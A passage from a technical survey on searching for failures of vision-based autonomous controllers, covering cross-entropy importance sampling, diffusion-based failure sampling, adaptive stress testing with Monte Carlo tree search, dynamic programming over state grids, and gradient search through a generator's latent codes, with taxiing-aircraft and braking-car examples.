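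Random mutation makes MAP-Elites slow when there are many variables. CMA-ME replaces random mutation with CMA-ES and changes the ranking so that candidates filling an empty cell come first, followed by those that most improve an occupied one. *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization* (2024) applies CMA-ME to the codes of a GAN that draws video-game levels, with the amount of sky and the number of enemies as descriptors. The GAN often produces invalid levels, so a separate optimisation program repairs them. Camera images cannot be repaired this way because nobody can write down exact rules for a valid image, so a failure search has to rely on the prior instead. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) points out that the game-level work generates content and involves no control.

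### Refitting a distribution to the best samples

The cross-entropy method is closely related to CMA-ES. It draws a large batch of candidates from a distribution, usually a Gaussian, keeps the best tenth or so, fits the distribution to them and repeats. Unlike CMA-ES, it has no evolution paths or separate step size.

The cross-entropy method also measures spread around the new mean, while CMA-ES measures the steps from the old one. In the worked example, the three best steps have a variance along the diagonal of only 0.15 around their own mean, but 0.93 around the old mean. With so few samples, the cross-entropy method would narrow its search in the direction in which it was making progress, and could stop well short of a failure. Hansen notes that the difference hardly matters with large populations and a wide starting distribution.

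In return, the cross-entropy method can estimate how common failures are. If $p$ is the prior and $q$ the fitted distribution, $N$ rollouts drawn from $q$ give the estimate

$$\hat P = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \mathbf 1[J(x_i)\le 0]\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}.$$

The ratio corrects for drawing dangerous codes more often than the prior would. This technique, importance sampling, can greatly reduce the number of rollouts needed. If one rollout in 10,000 fails, drawing from the prior takes about a million rollouts to estimate the failure probability to within 10%. However, the importance-sampling estimate is too low if $q$ misses a group of failures, which is likely when the failures lie in separate regions and $q$ is a single Gaussian.

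#### Sampling in the code space of a flow

Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Importance Sampling Through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows*, tried to reduce this problem by moving the search into latent codes. A normalizing flow is a network that maps Gaussian codes to outputs and can also run exactly backwards, so every output has one code. They trained flows on the outcomes of simulated runs and fitted the sampling distribution either to the codes or directly to the outcomes. With the cross-entropy method, the results were:

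| System | Error in estimated failure probability: codes | Error: outcomes | Coverage: codes | Coverage: outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot | +46% | −92% | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Racing car | −4% | −96% | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| F-16 avoiding the ground | −61% | −100% | 0.58 | 0.04 |

Coverage is the share of real failures that have a generated failure nearby. Searching the codes did better on every system and took fewer samples, but the estimate for the F-16 was still far too low.

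But the experiment assumes much is already known about the failures. The F-16 flow learned from a million simulated runs, about 4,300 of which would be failures at the measured rate of 0.43%. The search then looked for codes close to a region built from known examples, so it modelled failures that had already been found. It also generated outcomes, such as the aircraft's altitude and pitch, rather than the disturbances that led to them.

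#### Diffusion models as the fitted distribution

*Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) replaces the Gaussian with a diffusion model that takes a desired failure score and generates a whole sequence of disturbances intended to produce it. The method, DiFS, first trains the model on sequences drawn from the prior. In each round, it then generates sequences for target scores between the current threshold and failure, runs them, and lowers the threshold so that the best 30% or 50% score below it. It retrains the model on all sequences so far that score below the threshold, and stops when the threshold reaches failure.

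They compared DiFS with the cross-entropy method, which used a mixture of two Gaussians, and with adaptive stress testing, in which a reinforcement-learning agent chose each disturbance. All three had the same number of rollouts, 100,000 on the two hardest systems:

| System | Numbers varied | Failures under the prior | Measure | DiFS | Cross-entropy | Stress testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
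| Lunar lander | 400 | 1 in 1.8 million | Share failing | 67% | 0% | 91% |
| | | | Coverage | 0.88 | – | 0.03 |
| F-16 avoiding the ground | 1,200 | 1 in 9,100 | Share failing | 69% | 42% | 41% |
| | | | Coverage | 0.98 | 0.34 | 0.00 |

On the lander, stress testing had the highest share of failing samples but produced nearly the same failure each time, so that share alone is not enough to judge a search method. DiFS found much more varied failures, though it took 7.6 hours on the F-16, compared with 40 minutes for the cross-entropy method.

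The 1,200 numbers are errors in six sensor readings at each of 200 time steps. A braking rollout has slightly fewer code values, 952, so DiFS could search them without any change to the algorithm. But 100,000 rollouts are practical only with a fast generator, because at 6 seconds each, as with a rendered simulator, they would take a week.

The lander's failures also fit the earlier calculation for the taxiing aircraft. Although each sensor error was drawn independently from the prior, the failing sequences fell into two groups of mostly constant offsets, which made the lander drift to one side or the other.

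DiFS learns failures for a single starting state. In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025) added the starting state as an input for a test with two cars at a crossroads. They trained a separate model for each of the four roads the other car can arrive from, and each model can generate sensor errors for any initial positions and speeds within its case. This suits the search for failing codes, which also covers many starting states. With the other car coming from the south, random sampling found only 1,028 collisions in 707 million simulations, while training the diffusion model for that case took 16 hours on a single older graphics card.

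### Does a learned code space make failures easier to find?

*Representation Improvement in Latent Space for Search-Based Testing of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Humeniuk and Khomh, 2025) compares evolutionary search in a learned code space with the same kind of search over the original test parameters. Its method, RILaST, tests a drone that has to keep 1.5 m away from obstacles and a car that has to stay in its lane. The codes describe obstacle layouts and road shapes, not images.

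They first collected 10,000 tests for each system with an evolutionary search that replaced the failure score with a quick-to-compute substitute. For the drone, this was the length of a planned path around the obstacles, and for the car, it was the sharpest bend in the road. They then trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses data into roughly Gaussian codes and reconstructs the data from them. A second evolutionary search, with a population of 40, varied these codes and scored the resulting tests in the simulator. This search was limited to 200 simulations of four to five minutes each for the drone and to two hours for the car.

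Across their experiments, Humeniuk and Khomh report that searching the code space found 3 to 4.5 times as many failures as searching the original space, and that the failures were similarly diverse. In the comparison designed to isolate the effect of the code space, it found 3.6 times as many for the drone and 4.14 times as many for the car.

Most of this advantage seems to come from the training data. When the autoencoder was trained on random tests instead of difficult ones, searching its latent space found 71% more failures than searching the original space for the car, but showed no clear improvement for the drone. A generator trained mainly on images that confuse the controller might help in a similar way, but its prior would not reflect how often such images occur, so it could not be used to estimate how common failures are.

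None of the experiments in this table searches a generator's image codes in a closed loop:

| Work | What the search varies | Closed loop | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nesmachnow and Toutouh | GAN codes | No | Yes |
| *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) | Image generator's codes, with CMA-ES | No | Yes |
| *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers* | System parameters, with CMA-ES | Yes | No |
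| Humeniuk and Khomh | Codes for roads and obstacles | Yes | No |
| Delecki and colleagues | Sensor errors or motor disturbances | Yes | No |
| Wang and colleagues | Sensor errors | Yes | No |
| Kruse and colleagues | Codes for simulated outcomes | Only in the training runs | No |

The algorithms require only numbers to vary and a score to rank them by, so they would run on image codes without modification. Their performance would depend on how smoothly the failure score changes with the codes. A sensor error of 2 m usually has an effect between those of 1 m and 3 m, but a code halfway between two others may produce an image that the controller responds to quite differently from either.

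## How does Monte Carlo tree search build a failure one frame at a time?

Unlike CMA-ES and Bayesian optimisation, Monte Carlo tree search chooses each code based on the state that the earlier codes led to, so it can try many endings for the same promising start.

Trying every sequence is rarely possible. With four candidate codes per frame, 16 frames give $4^{16}$ sequences, or about 4.3 billion, which would take 50 days to run at a thousand rollouts per second. For the braking car, even two codes per frame give about $4\times10^{71}$ sequences. A tree search runs a tiny fraction of these, concentrating on sequences that begin like the ones that have come closest to failure.

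### Rewarding likely failures

Tree search for failures grew up within a framework called adaptive stress testing. An adversary chooses a disturbance at every step and receives a reward, and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards) improves its choices. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, used it on a prototype of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending mid-air collision. They looked for the most likely failure, not the worst one, because a sufficiently extreme disturbance can almost always cause an accident. If $x_t$ is the disturbance at step $t$ and $E$ the set of failure states, the problem is

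$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_{T-1}}\ \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad\text{subject to}\quad s_T\in E.$$

The reward turns this into a sum over steps:

$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the rollout ends in failure}\\ -d & \text{if it ends without one}\\ \log p(x_t\mid s_t) & \text{at every earlier step.}\end{cases}$$

Here $R_E$ is a nonnegative constant, and $d$ is the miss distance, which can be the failure score. Adding log-probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the most likely failure gets the highest total reward of any failure. The gap between $R_E$ and $-d$ has to be large enough that a failure always gets a higher total reward than a likely but safe rollout. Every failure gets the same $R_E$, whether the aircraft leaves the runway by 1 cm or 5 m.

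For latent codes, the log-probability comes from the prior. It is $-\tfrac12\|z_t\|^2$ plus a constant under a Gaussian prior, and $-\tfrac12\|\varepsilon_t\|^2$ plus a constant under the autoregressive rule. Under a uniform prior only the constant is left, and it can distort the search unless it is dropped. The taxiing codes fill a square of area 2.56, so each frame adds −0.94 to the reward and early failures score higher. The braking codes fill a four-dimensional box with sides of 0.02, so each frame adds +15.6 and delaying the crash would raise the reward.

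The reward does not depend on whether the controller could have prevented the accident. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) reports that the method tends to find unavoidable failures and to repeat the same types. Adding knowledge about driving to the search produced a larger and more varied set of failures. A search that may choose its starting state would need a similar correction on the braking benchmark, where most collisions are unavoidable. The basic framework is still in use, for instance for ships in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026).

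### One iteration of the search

Each node of the tree is a state, and each branch leaving it is a latent code. For each node, the program stores the number of visits, $N(s)$. For each branch, it stores the number of times it has used the branch, $N(s,z)$, and the average return that followed, $Q(s,z)$. The return is the sum of the rewards from that point to the end. One iteration has five parts.

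1. **Selection.** Starting at the root, follow the branch with the largest value of
$$Q(s,z) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(s)}{N(s,z)}}.$$
The second term is a bonus for branches that the search has rarely used, and $c$ sets its size. This is the upper-confidence rule.
2. **Progressive widening.** A latent code can take infinitely many values, so a node never runs out of untried ones. At each node on the way down, the search adds a new code only if the node has fewer than $kN(s)^\alpha$ codes so far, and otherwise selects among the existing ones.
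3. **Expansion.** Run the loop for one step with the new code and add the resulting state to the tree.
4. **Random completion.** Choose the remaining codes at random until the horizon. Papers on tree search call this step the rollout. Here a rollout is the whole run from the initial state, so each iteration costs one rollout.
5. **Backup.** Go back up the path. For each branch, add 1 to $N(s,z)$ and move the average towards the new return $q$:
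$$Q(s,z) \leftarrow Q(s,z) + \frac{q - Q(s,z)}{N(s,z)}.$$

The best sequence often turns up during a random completion, which the tree does not store, so Lee and colleagues record it separately. A code that leads to failure through only one of many continuations gets a poor average, so the search may explore it too little. Because identical codes produce identical rollouts here, a program could back up the best return instead of the average.

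Widening keeps the tree shallow. With $k=1$ and $\alpha=0.5$, a root with 10,000 visits has about 100 codes. If the visits were spread evenly, each code would get 100 visits and have 10 codes below it, and each of those would get 10 visits and have three or four below it. The tree would be four or five frames deep, and a taxiing rollout would draw its other 11 or 12 codes at random. The upper-confidence rule makes the tree deeper along promising branches. To reach later frames, a program can also fix the best first code after a while and grow a new tree from the next frame.

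Monte Carlo tree search can find far more failures than random sampling. Lee and colleagues gave both methods the same computing time on 100 encounters between two aircraft. Tree search found more near-collisions as the time increased, while random sampling found none at any of the budgets tested.

### A tree with two codes per frame

Suppose the taxiing aircraft starts 1 m from the centreline, and at each frame the search can choose code A, which makes the aircraft steer left, or code B, which makes it steer right. Widening is unnecessary with only two codes, so the search tries each code once at every node before it applies the selection rule. Let the return be the negative of the failure score, and let $c = 2$. The failure scores below are invented.

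| Rollout | Rule's value for A | Rule's value for B | Codes chosen in the tree | Failure score (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | A | 6 |
| 2 | – | – | B | 7 |
| 3 | −4.33 | −5.33 | A, A | 5 |
| 4 | −4.02 | −4.90 | A, B | 8 |
| 5 | −4.97 | −4.65 | B, A | 2 |
| 6 | −4.87 | −2.71 | B, B | 8 |
| 7 | −4.79 | −4.12 | B, A, A | −0.4 |

Before the fifth rollout, A has an average return of −(6 + 5 + 8)/3 = −6.33 after three uses, and B has −7 after one. The bonus is $2\sqrt{(\ln 4)/3} = 1.36$ for A and $2\sqrt{\ln 4} = 2.35$ for B, which lifts B above A. Without the bonus, the fifth rollout would have started with A again. Instead it starts with B, A and comes within 2 m of the edge. Two rollouts later, the search steers the aircraft right and then left, and it leaves the runway.

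The constant $c$ has to match the units of the return. If the scores were in centimetres, a bonus of 2.35 would make almost no difference, and $c$ would have to be 200.

### The taxiing experiment

Julian and colleagues used this kind of search in their taxiing experiment, with pixel disturbances instead of latent codes. Their rudder rule was $r = 0.015\,d + 0.008\,\theta$, where $d$ is the crosstrack position. The controller looked safe in ordinary tests. In 400 runs with undisturbed images under four kinds of cloud, the aircraft was never more than about 1 m from the centreline after 20 seconds.

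Julian and colleagues use a verification tool, Marabou, to compute the pixel changes, so the tree chooses one number per frame instead of 128. The sign of this number, $\delta$, gives the direction of the push, and its size sets the limit on the pixel changes. For a given image and limit, Marabou either finds a permitted disturbance that changes the rudder command by at least $\epsilon$ or proves that none exists. The program runs ten of these checks in parallel with evenly spaced values of $\epsilon$, which narrows the range for the largest possible change to an eleventh of its width. Repeating this soon determines the largest change to within 0.003.

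They also assigned each disturbance a probability using a Gaussian in $\delta$. The printed results are consistent with a standard deviation of 0.01. With that value, each frame would contribute $-0.92 - \tfrac12(\delta/0.01)^2$ to the log-likelihood. Actions are evenly spaced from $-\delta_{\max}$ to $\delta_{\max}$, so with two actions every disturbance has magnitude $\delta_{\max}$. The table also includes deep Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method.

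| Actions | Largest pixel change | Tree search: steps to failure | Tree search: log-likelihood | Deep Q-learning: steps | Deep Q-learning: log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.027 | no failure | – | – | – |
| 2 | 0.028 | 26 | −125.8 | – | – |
| 2 | 0.029 | 24 | −123.0 | – | – |
| 2 | 0.035 | 21 | −147.9 | 28 | −197.2 |
| 2 | 0.040 | 11 | −98.1 | – | – |
| 3 | 0.035 | 35 | −215.9 | – | – |
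| 4 | 0.035 | 35 | −213.9 | 39 | −252.9 |
| 6 | 0.035 | 46 | −249.5 | 27 | −166.7 |

The most likely failure uses the strongest disturbances. A push of 0.040 is much less likely than one of 0.028, but 11 of them are enough to cause a failure, and together they are more likely than 26 of the weaker pushes. Half of the difference comes from the constant −0.92 per frame, which penalises long sequences regardless of their disturbances.

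In the last three rows, tree search returned failures far less likely than the 21-step failure with log-likelihood −147.9. That failure was available in all three, because every larger set of actions still includes the two full-strength pushes. Adding weak disturbances gave the search more sequences to explore, and it ran out of time before it found the more likely failures. Widening the set to a continuous range of codes would make this worse.

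Choosing good disturbances mattered at least as much as the tree. The random disturbances described earlier took about as long to compute as Marabou's but never caused a failure. When the researchers reconstructed full-size images from the disturbed ones in the failures, the lines at the taxiway's edge had become so dark that they were hard to make out, which suggests that the controller's network relies on them.

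### Training a network to choose the disturbances

Tree search starts over for each initial state, and what it finds at one node doesn't affect its estimates at similar nodes. Deep Q-learning trains a network to predict the return of every action in any state, so what it learns in one state can inform its estimates in similar ones. In the taxiing experiment, training took 24 to 36 hours, compared with 1 to 6 hours for tree search. Deep Q-learning did worse than tree search with two or four actions and much better with six. The trained network can also attack from any starting state.

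*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) compared tree search with a deep reinforcement learning method whose network outputs a distribution over disturbances. A simulated car approached a crosswalk while the adversary controlled the pedestrians' accelerations and the car's sensor errors.

| Scenario | Tree search: simulator steps, as printed | Tree search: average per run | Deep learning: simulator steps | Tree search: reward | Deep learning: reward |
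|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, close to the road | 491 million | 4.9 million | 0.8 million | −131 | −62 |
| One pedestrian, further back | 1.85 million | 18,500 | 0.8 million | −38 | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians | 1.61 billion | 16.1 million | 1 million | −161 | −52 |

They conclude that deep learning needs less than 1% of the simulator steps that tree search needs, but their own figures put the share at 43% in the second scenario. They also multiplied the average for tree search by 100 to allow for its variation between runs. Without that factor, tree search was much faster in the second scenario and 6 to 16 times slower in the others. The step count for tree search also stops at the first collision, although the search continues looking for likelier ones.

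Deep learning's advantage is clearer in the rewards. The tree search chose only a random seed at each step, and the seed determined all the pedestrians' movements and sensor errors together, so the search could not set the sensor errors to zero. Many small, useless errors made its failures look less likely. Without them, its reward in the first scenario rises from −131 to −71, close to deep learning's −62.

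A network could choose latent codes in the same way, taking the state as input. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, trained a network to alter a fixed controller's observations based on the state. Its attacks were much stronger than earlier ones, but it changes the observations directly, without a generator to keep them realistic.

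### Latent codes as the choices

Nobody appears to have published a tree search over a generator's latent codes, although Katz and colleagues suggest using their method to find failing trajectories. In the closest precedent, *How Do We Fail?* (2022), tree search chooses random seeds that generate disturbances to the data a self-driving car's perception system receives.

Monte Carlo tree search would need few changes to use latent codes instead of random seeds. At each new branch, a program draws a code from the prior, generates the image and runs the controller. Two similar codes usually give similar images, so the search could add slightly altered copies of a node's best code instead of always drawing new ones. Altering a seed slightly would not help in the same way, because even seeds 1000 and 1001 give unrelated disturbances.

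Like disturbances, codes can each be reduced to one number, because a code affects the taxiing aircraft only through the steering angle. At each state, the program can generate images for the 289 codes on a grid and keep only the two that steer furthest left and right. Two choices at each of 16 steps give $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ sequences, few enough to try them all. This takes about 19 million images, because the program needs 289 at each of the 65,535 states where it chooses a code.

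Each path in the tree already records the current code, so the program can easily limit how far the code moves per frame by offering only nearby codes as branches. If the random completions draw an independent code for every frame, the errors largely cancel out in the slow steering loop, so a dangerous start looks much like a harmless one. Holding the last code until the horizon would give a clearer signal.

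Choosing a new code at each of the braking car's 238 frames would make the tree too deep to search usefully. Holding each code for 20 frames, or one second, reduces this to 12 choices in sequence.

### When a table can replace the tree

If codes can change freely between frames, the worst continuation depends only on the aircraft's current state and the time left. Even so, a tree gives separate nodes to two paths that arrive at the same position and heading. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) proves a related result, that the best adversary against a fixed controller satisfies a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state in terms of the values of the states that can follow it.

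Dynamic programming solves such an equation backwards from the horizon. Let $m(s) = 10 - |p|$ be the taxiing aircraft's margin, and $V_t(s)$ the lowest failure score that any choice of codes can produce from state $s$ at frame $t$ onwards. At the horizon, $V_T(s) = m(s)$. For earlier frames,

$$V_t(s) = \min\Big\{\,m(s),\ \min_z V_{t+1}\big(f(s,\pi(G(s,z)))\big)\Big\}.$$

If it matters only whether a failure occurs, the recursion becomes $V_t(s) = \min_z V_{t+1}(s')$, where $s'$ is the next state. $V$ is 0 in the unsafe set at every step and 1 everywhere else at the horizon.

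Katz and colleagues divided the range of positions and headings into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells. With 289 candidate codes for each cell, a table of next states needs 4.7 million images, as many as about 300,000 rollouts. The program calculates each next state once and reuses it for all 16 frames. It finds the worst of about $10^{39}$ code sequences from each cell, apart from errors introduced by the grid. Because next states fall between grid points, the program has to interpolate, so any failure it finds should be confirmed in an actual rollout.

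Katz and colleagues used a similar recursion for their safety proof. They set $F(c) = 1$ for unsafe cells, and for every other cell

$$F(c) = \max_{c'} F(c'),$$

where $c'$ runs over all the cells that the aircraft might reach next. Because they bounded the steering angle over a whole cell and all permitted codes, this includes some moves that cannot happen. A cell with $F = 0$ is therefore safe for certain, while $F = 1$ leaves the question open. A table built from 289 sampled codes has the opposite weakness, since it can miss a harmful code between the samples.

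#### The braking car

The braking system needs even fewer images. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes its generator as conditioned only on distance, so the same images work for every speed. With 100 distances and five values for each of the four latent variables, 62,500 images are enough.

In a twentieth of a second, a car slower than 6 m/s moves less than 0.3 m. If the grid's distances are 0.6 m apart, a program that rounds each new distance to the nearest grid point would leave that car where it was. Interpolating avoids this, but interpolation errors add up over 238 steps, so a finer grid is advisable.

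Many starting states need no search. Even with no braking, the car slows by 2.53 m/s², so from speed $v$ it stops within about $v^2/5.06$ metres. A car travelling at 10 m/s with more than 20 m of clear road therefore cannot crash, whatever images the generator produces. *Closing the Loop* uses this argument to settle 1,105 of the 3,868 cells that Cai and colleagues had left undecided. Nearly two fifths of the benchmark's starting states are safe for this reason, and a little under a third lead to a crash even with full braking, so the images can affect the outcome only in the remaining 30% or so. A tree search can use the same test to abandon a branch as soon as the car is certain to stop in time.

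#### Coherent codes

If the code may change only a little per frame, the current code becomes part of the state:

$$W_t(s,z) = \min\Big\{\,m(s),\ \min_{|z'-z|\le\delta} W_{t+1}\big(f(s,\pi(G(s,z))),\,z'\big)\Big\}.$$

For taxiing, this makes 16,384 × 289 = 4.7 million combined states. With $\delta = 0.1$, each has at most nine possible next codes on the grid. The number of images stays the same, because each image still depends on one state and one code. A table of this size is manageable, but every further latent variable multiplies its size by 17. The table would be far too large for a generator with 50 latent variables, or for a full flight simulator, whose state includes much more than position and heading. Tree search still works in both cases, although with 50 latent variables it can try only a few of the possible codes at each node.

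### Unsafe states from simulator images

A table can also use images from an ordinary simulator. In *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty and Bansal computed the set of all starting states from which a controller fails. They placed a 101 × 101 × 101 grid over a taxiing aircraft's crosstrack position, heading and distance along the runway, and rendered an image in X-Plane at each of the roughly one million grid points. The controller's response to each image determined how the aircraft would move from that point. They then worked backwards numerically from the runway's edges to find each starting state's failure score, which is the smallest margin the aircraft reaches from that state.

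Each state has exactly one image in this method, so there is no latent code to minimise over. The whole computation took about 6.5 hours. Chakraborty and Bansal estimate that simulating a trajectory from every grid point would have taken 67.5 days. At 6 seconds per trajectory, that is about a million trajectories, which matches the number of grid points but not the $10^5$ printed in the paper.

They repeated the calculation for an imaginary network that always estimates the state correctly. If a starting state is unsafe with the real network but safe with the imaginary one, the failure must come from the camera images or how the network processes them.

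One unusually large unsafe region lay 110 m along the runway, where the network mistook a marking at the side for the centreline and steered towards it. When the researchers covered the marking with a runway-coloured patch, the aircraft stayed on course. The same starting position was safe at night because the marking was too dark to cause the mistake. Near the left edge at 190 m, however, the controller did worse at night because the network could not detect the centreline and steered the aircraft off the runway.

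Every new condition requires a new set of images, so covering 289 conditions with X-Plane would take about 78 days at the same speed. Even then, the images could not change from one condition to another during a run without a minimisation at each step. A small generator would be much faster, but the one Katz and colleagues trained would probably not show the confusing marking, because its training images begin about 300 m down the runway.

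## When can gradients be followed through the generator, controller and dynamics?

Gradient descent uses derivatives, which the black-box methods and tree search do without. After each rollout, it moves every code a little in the direction that lowers the failure score:

$$z_t \leftarrow z_t - \eta\,\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_t}.$$

The number $\eta$ sets the step size. If a latent variable leaves its permitted range, the program clips it to the nearest permitted value. Clipping is safer here than in CMA-ES, because gradient descent has no sampling distribution for clipping to distort.

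Gradient search works well on single images. *Generating Latent Space-Aware Test Cases for Neural Networks using Gradient-Based Search* (Speth, Jasper and colleagues, 2025) looked for images of traffic signs that a classifier gets wrong. The decoder of a conditional variational autoencoder generated each image from a chosen type of sign and 16 latent variables. The search started from a random code, took 20 gradient steps and kept every variable within 0.5 of its starting value. The classifier got 76% of the resulting images wrong, compared with 8% of images from random codes. A more accurate classifier got 44% and 2% wrong.

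In a closed loop, a latent code affects the score through all the images, control actions and states that follow it, so the gradient has to be computed through them too. This isn't necessary for a sign classifier, because its answer has no effect on the next image.

### The gradient for one code

Suppose the rollout reaches its smallest margin at frame $t^*$. Write $o_t = G(s_t, z_t)$ for the image, $u_t = \pi(o_t)$ for the action and $m(s)$ for the margin. The code $z_k$ first changes the image at frame $k$, which changes the action, which changes the next state. By the chain rule, its effect on that state is

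$$B_k = \frac{\partial f}{\partial u}\,\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial o}\,\frac{\partial G}{\partial z}\bigg|_{\text{frame }k}.$$

A changed state then affects the following state in two ways. It does so directly through the dynamics, since an aircraft further left stays further left. It also changes the next image, and the controller reacts to that:

$$A_t = \frac{\partial f}{\partial s} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial u}\,\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial o}\,\frac{\partial G}{\partial s}\bigg|_{\text{frame }t}.$$

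This table of derivatives is the closed-loop Jacobian. Multiplying the Jacobians of all the frames between the code and the worst moment gives the full gradient:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_k} = \frac{\partial m}{\partial s}(s_{t^*})\;A_{t^*-1}\,A_{t^*-2}\cdots A_{k+1}\;B_k .$$

For the taxiing aircraft, the first factor has two entries and each $A_t$ is a 2 × 2 matrix. The 128 pixels appear only inside $A_t$ and $B_k$, where the derivatives of the controller and the generator are multiplied. Codes at or after frame $t^*$ have a gradient of zero because they come too late to affect the smallest margin.

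A program does not need to multiply this out separately for every code. It starts with $\lambda_{t^*} = \partial m/\partial s$ and works backwards:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_t} = \lambda_{t+1}B_t, \qquad \lambda_t = \lambda_{t+1}A_t .$$

A single backward pass gives the gradient for every code, and $\lambda_0$ is the gradient for the initial state.

### The taxiing loop in numbers

In the linearised taxiing loop, a code only adds an error $b$ to the estimated position. With each steering angle held for one second, and angles in degrees, the Jacobian is

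$$A = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.087\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0.041\\ 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}-0.74 & -0.44\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.97 & 0.069\\ -0.74 & 0.56\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first matrix describes the aircraft without steering. The product after it describes how the controller detects a deviation through the image and corrects it.

Suppose the worst moment comes at second 16, with the aircraft left of the centreline. The table shows how far a 1 m error to the right in a single estimate shifts the aircraft's position at second 16. The last row leaves out the path through the image.

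| Second at which the error occurs | 0 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift at second 16 (m) | −0.011 | −0.034 | −0.077 | −0.113 | −0.031 |
| Shift without the image path (m) | −1.00 | −0.74 | −0.48 | −0.22 | −0.031 |

An error at second 12 has the largest effect, since the aircraft takes about four seconds to respond fully. An error on the first picture has a tenth of that effect, because the controller has 16 seconds to correct it. In the simplified continuous equation, the effect fades roughly as $e^{-0.22t}$, which leaves 3% after 16 seconds. Holding the steering angle makes it fade slightly faster, multiplying it by 0.77 each frame.

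The gradient for a code is these numbers multiplied by the code's effect on the estimate. If raising a latent variable by 0.1 moves the estimate 0.5 m to the right, raising it only at second 12 lowers the failure score by 5.7 cm, only at second 0 by 0.6 cm, and at all 16 frames by 49 cm.

### Products that vanish or explode

The loop is stable, so the first code has little effect on the score and its small gradient is correct. But a search that takes steps in proportion to the gradient hardly moves the early codes. In the example, a step that raises the code at second 12 by 0.1 and the others in proportion lowers the score by 35 cm instead of 49. Speth and colleagues use only the sign of each derivative, so every variable moves by the same amount. In a closed loop, this rule would move the early codes as far as the later ones.

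Searching over the noise in the autoregressive rule also helps, because the first code then carries over into all later ones and its gradient sums their effects. With $\rho = 0.9$ and an error proportional to the code, the first code's effect on the final position rises from 0.011 m to 0.39 m per metre of initial error.

In an unstable loop the product grows instead. If each Jacobian stretches a deviation by 10%, the 238 frames of a braking rollout multiply it by about 7 billion. A factor of 0.9 per frame would shrink it to about $10^{-11}$ of its original size. The braking car lies between these extremes. Braking a little more at one frame lowers the speed for the rest of the approach, so the effect does not fade unless the controller compensates in response to later images. Raising the braking command by 0.1 for one frame, three seconds before the car stops, leaves the car 8 cm further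 from the obstacle.

*Gradients are Not All You Need* (2021) suggests, as a rule of thumb, following gradients when the Jacobian has small eigenvalues (the factors by which it stretches or shrinks deviations) and trying black-box methods otherwise. Calculating gradients more carefully does not help in chaotic systems, where small deviations keep growing. *Differentiability in Unrolled Training of Neural Physics Simulators on Transient Dynamics* (2024) points out that exploding gradients are a property of such systems, not an error in the computation.

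#### Cutting the chain

A common remedy is to truncate the product by stopping the backward pass after a fixed number of frames. In the taxiing loop, the last eight codes account for 73% of the total influence and the last twelve for 93%, so truncation loses little. It loses much more for the braking car, because early errors persist.

A program can also detach one path, treating its derivative as zero while leaving the rollout unchanged. In *RADIUM*, Dawson, Parashar and Fan (2024) mention KING, an earlier driving method that skips the rendering step in the backward pass and still finds failures. The last row of the table shows the effect of detaching the image path for the taxiing aircraft. The gradient then omits the controller's later corrections, so it exaggerates the first code's effect almost ninetyfold and makes the earliest codes look the most important. Its signs are still right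 in this loop, so steps based on signs would work, but in a loop that oscillates the signs could also be wrong.

In *Autonomous Vehicle Controllers From End-to-End Differentiable Simulation*, Nachkov, Paudel and Van Gool (2024) train driving controllers without passing gradients through the simulator's state from one time step to the next. They can do this because each step has its own target, the position that a recorded driver reached at that time. A failure search has no such targets. If it stopped gradients at every frame, the gradient for a code would reflect only the 3 cm by which that code moves the aircraft in the next second.

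Another approach avoids the long product altogether by treating the intermediate states as variables too. For the taxiing aircraft, the search would choose 16 states as well as 16 codes, and minimise

$$J(s_1,\dots,s_{16}) + \mu\sum_t\big\|\,s_{t+1} - f(s_t,\pi(G(s_t,z_t)))\,\big\|^2 .$$

The penalty pulls each state towards the one the loop would produce. Each term spans a single step, so no derivative passes through more than one Jacobian. The aircraft's state has two numbers, so optimizing over the states adds only 32 variables. The result still has to be confirmed with a real rollout.

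*Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (Psenka, Rabbat and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to plan actions inside a learned model of a visual task. The states are long vectors of image features, and tiny, meaningless changes to such a vector could make the model predict that the goal was one step away. Detaching the gradient with respect to the model's input states raised the success rate on one task from 46.6% to 59.0%. A state made up of a position and a heading leaves much less room for such meaningless changes.

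### A minimum that sees one moment

The failure score's gradient comes only from the worst moment. In the earlier example of an aircraft that starts 9 m off the centreline and steers back, the worst moment is the start, so the gradient with respect to every code is zero and the search cannot begin.

A smoothed minimum spreads the gradient over several moments. The usual formula is

$$J_\beta = -\frac1\beta\log\sum_t e^{-\beta m_t}, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{-\beta m_t}}{\sum_j e^{-\beta m_j}},$$

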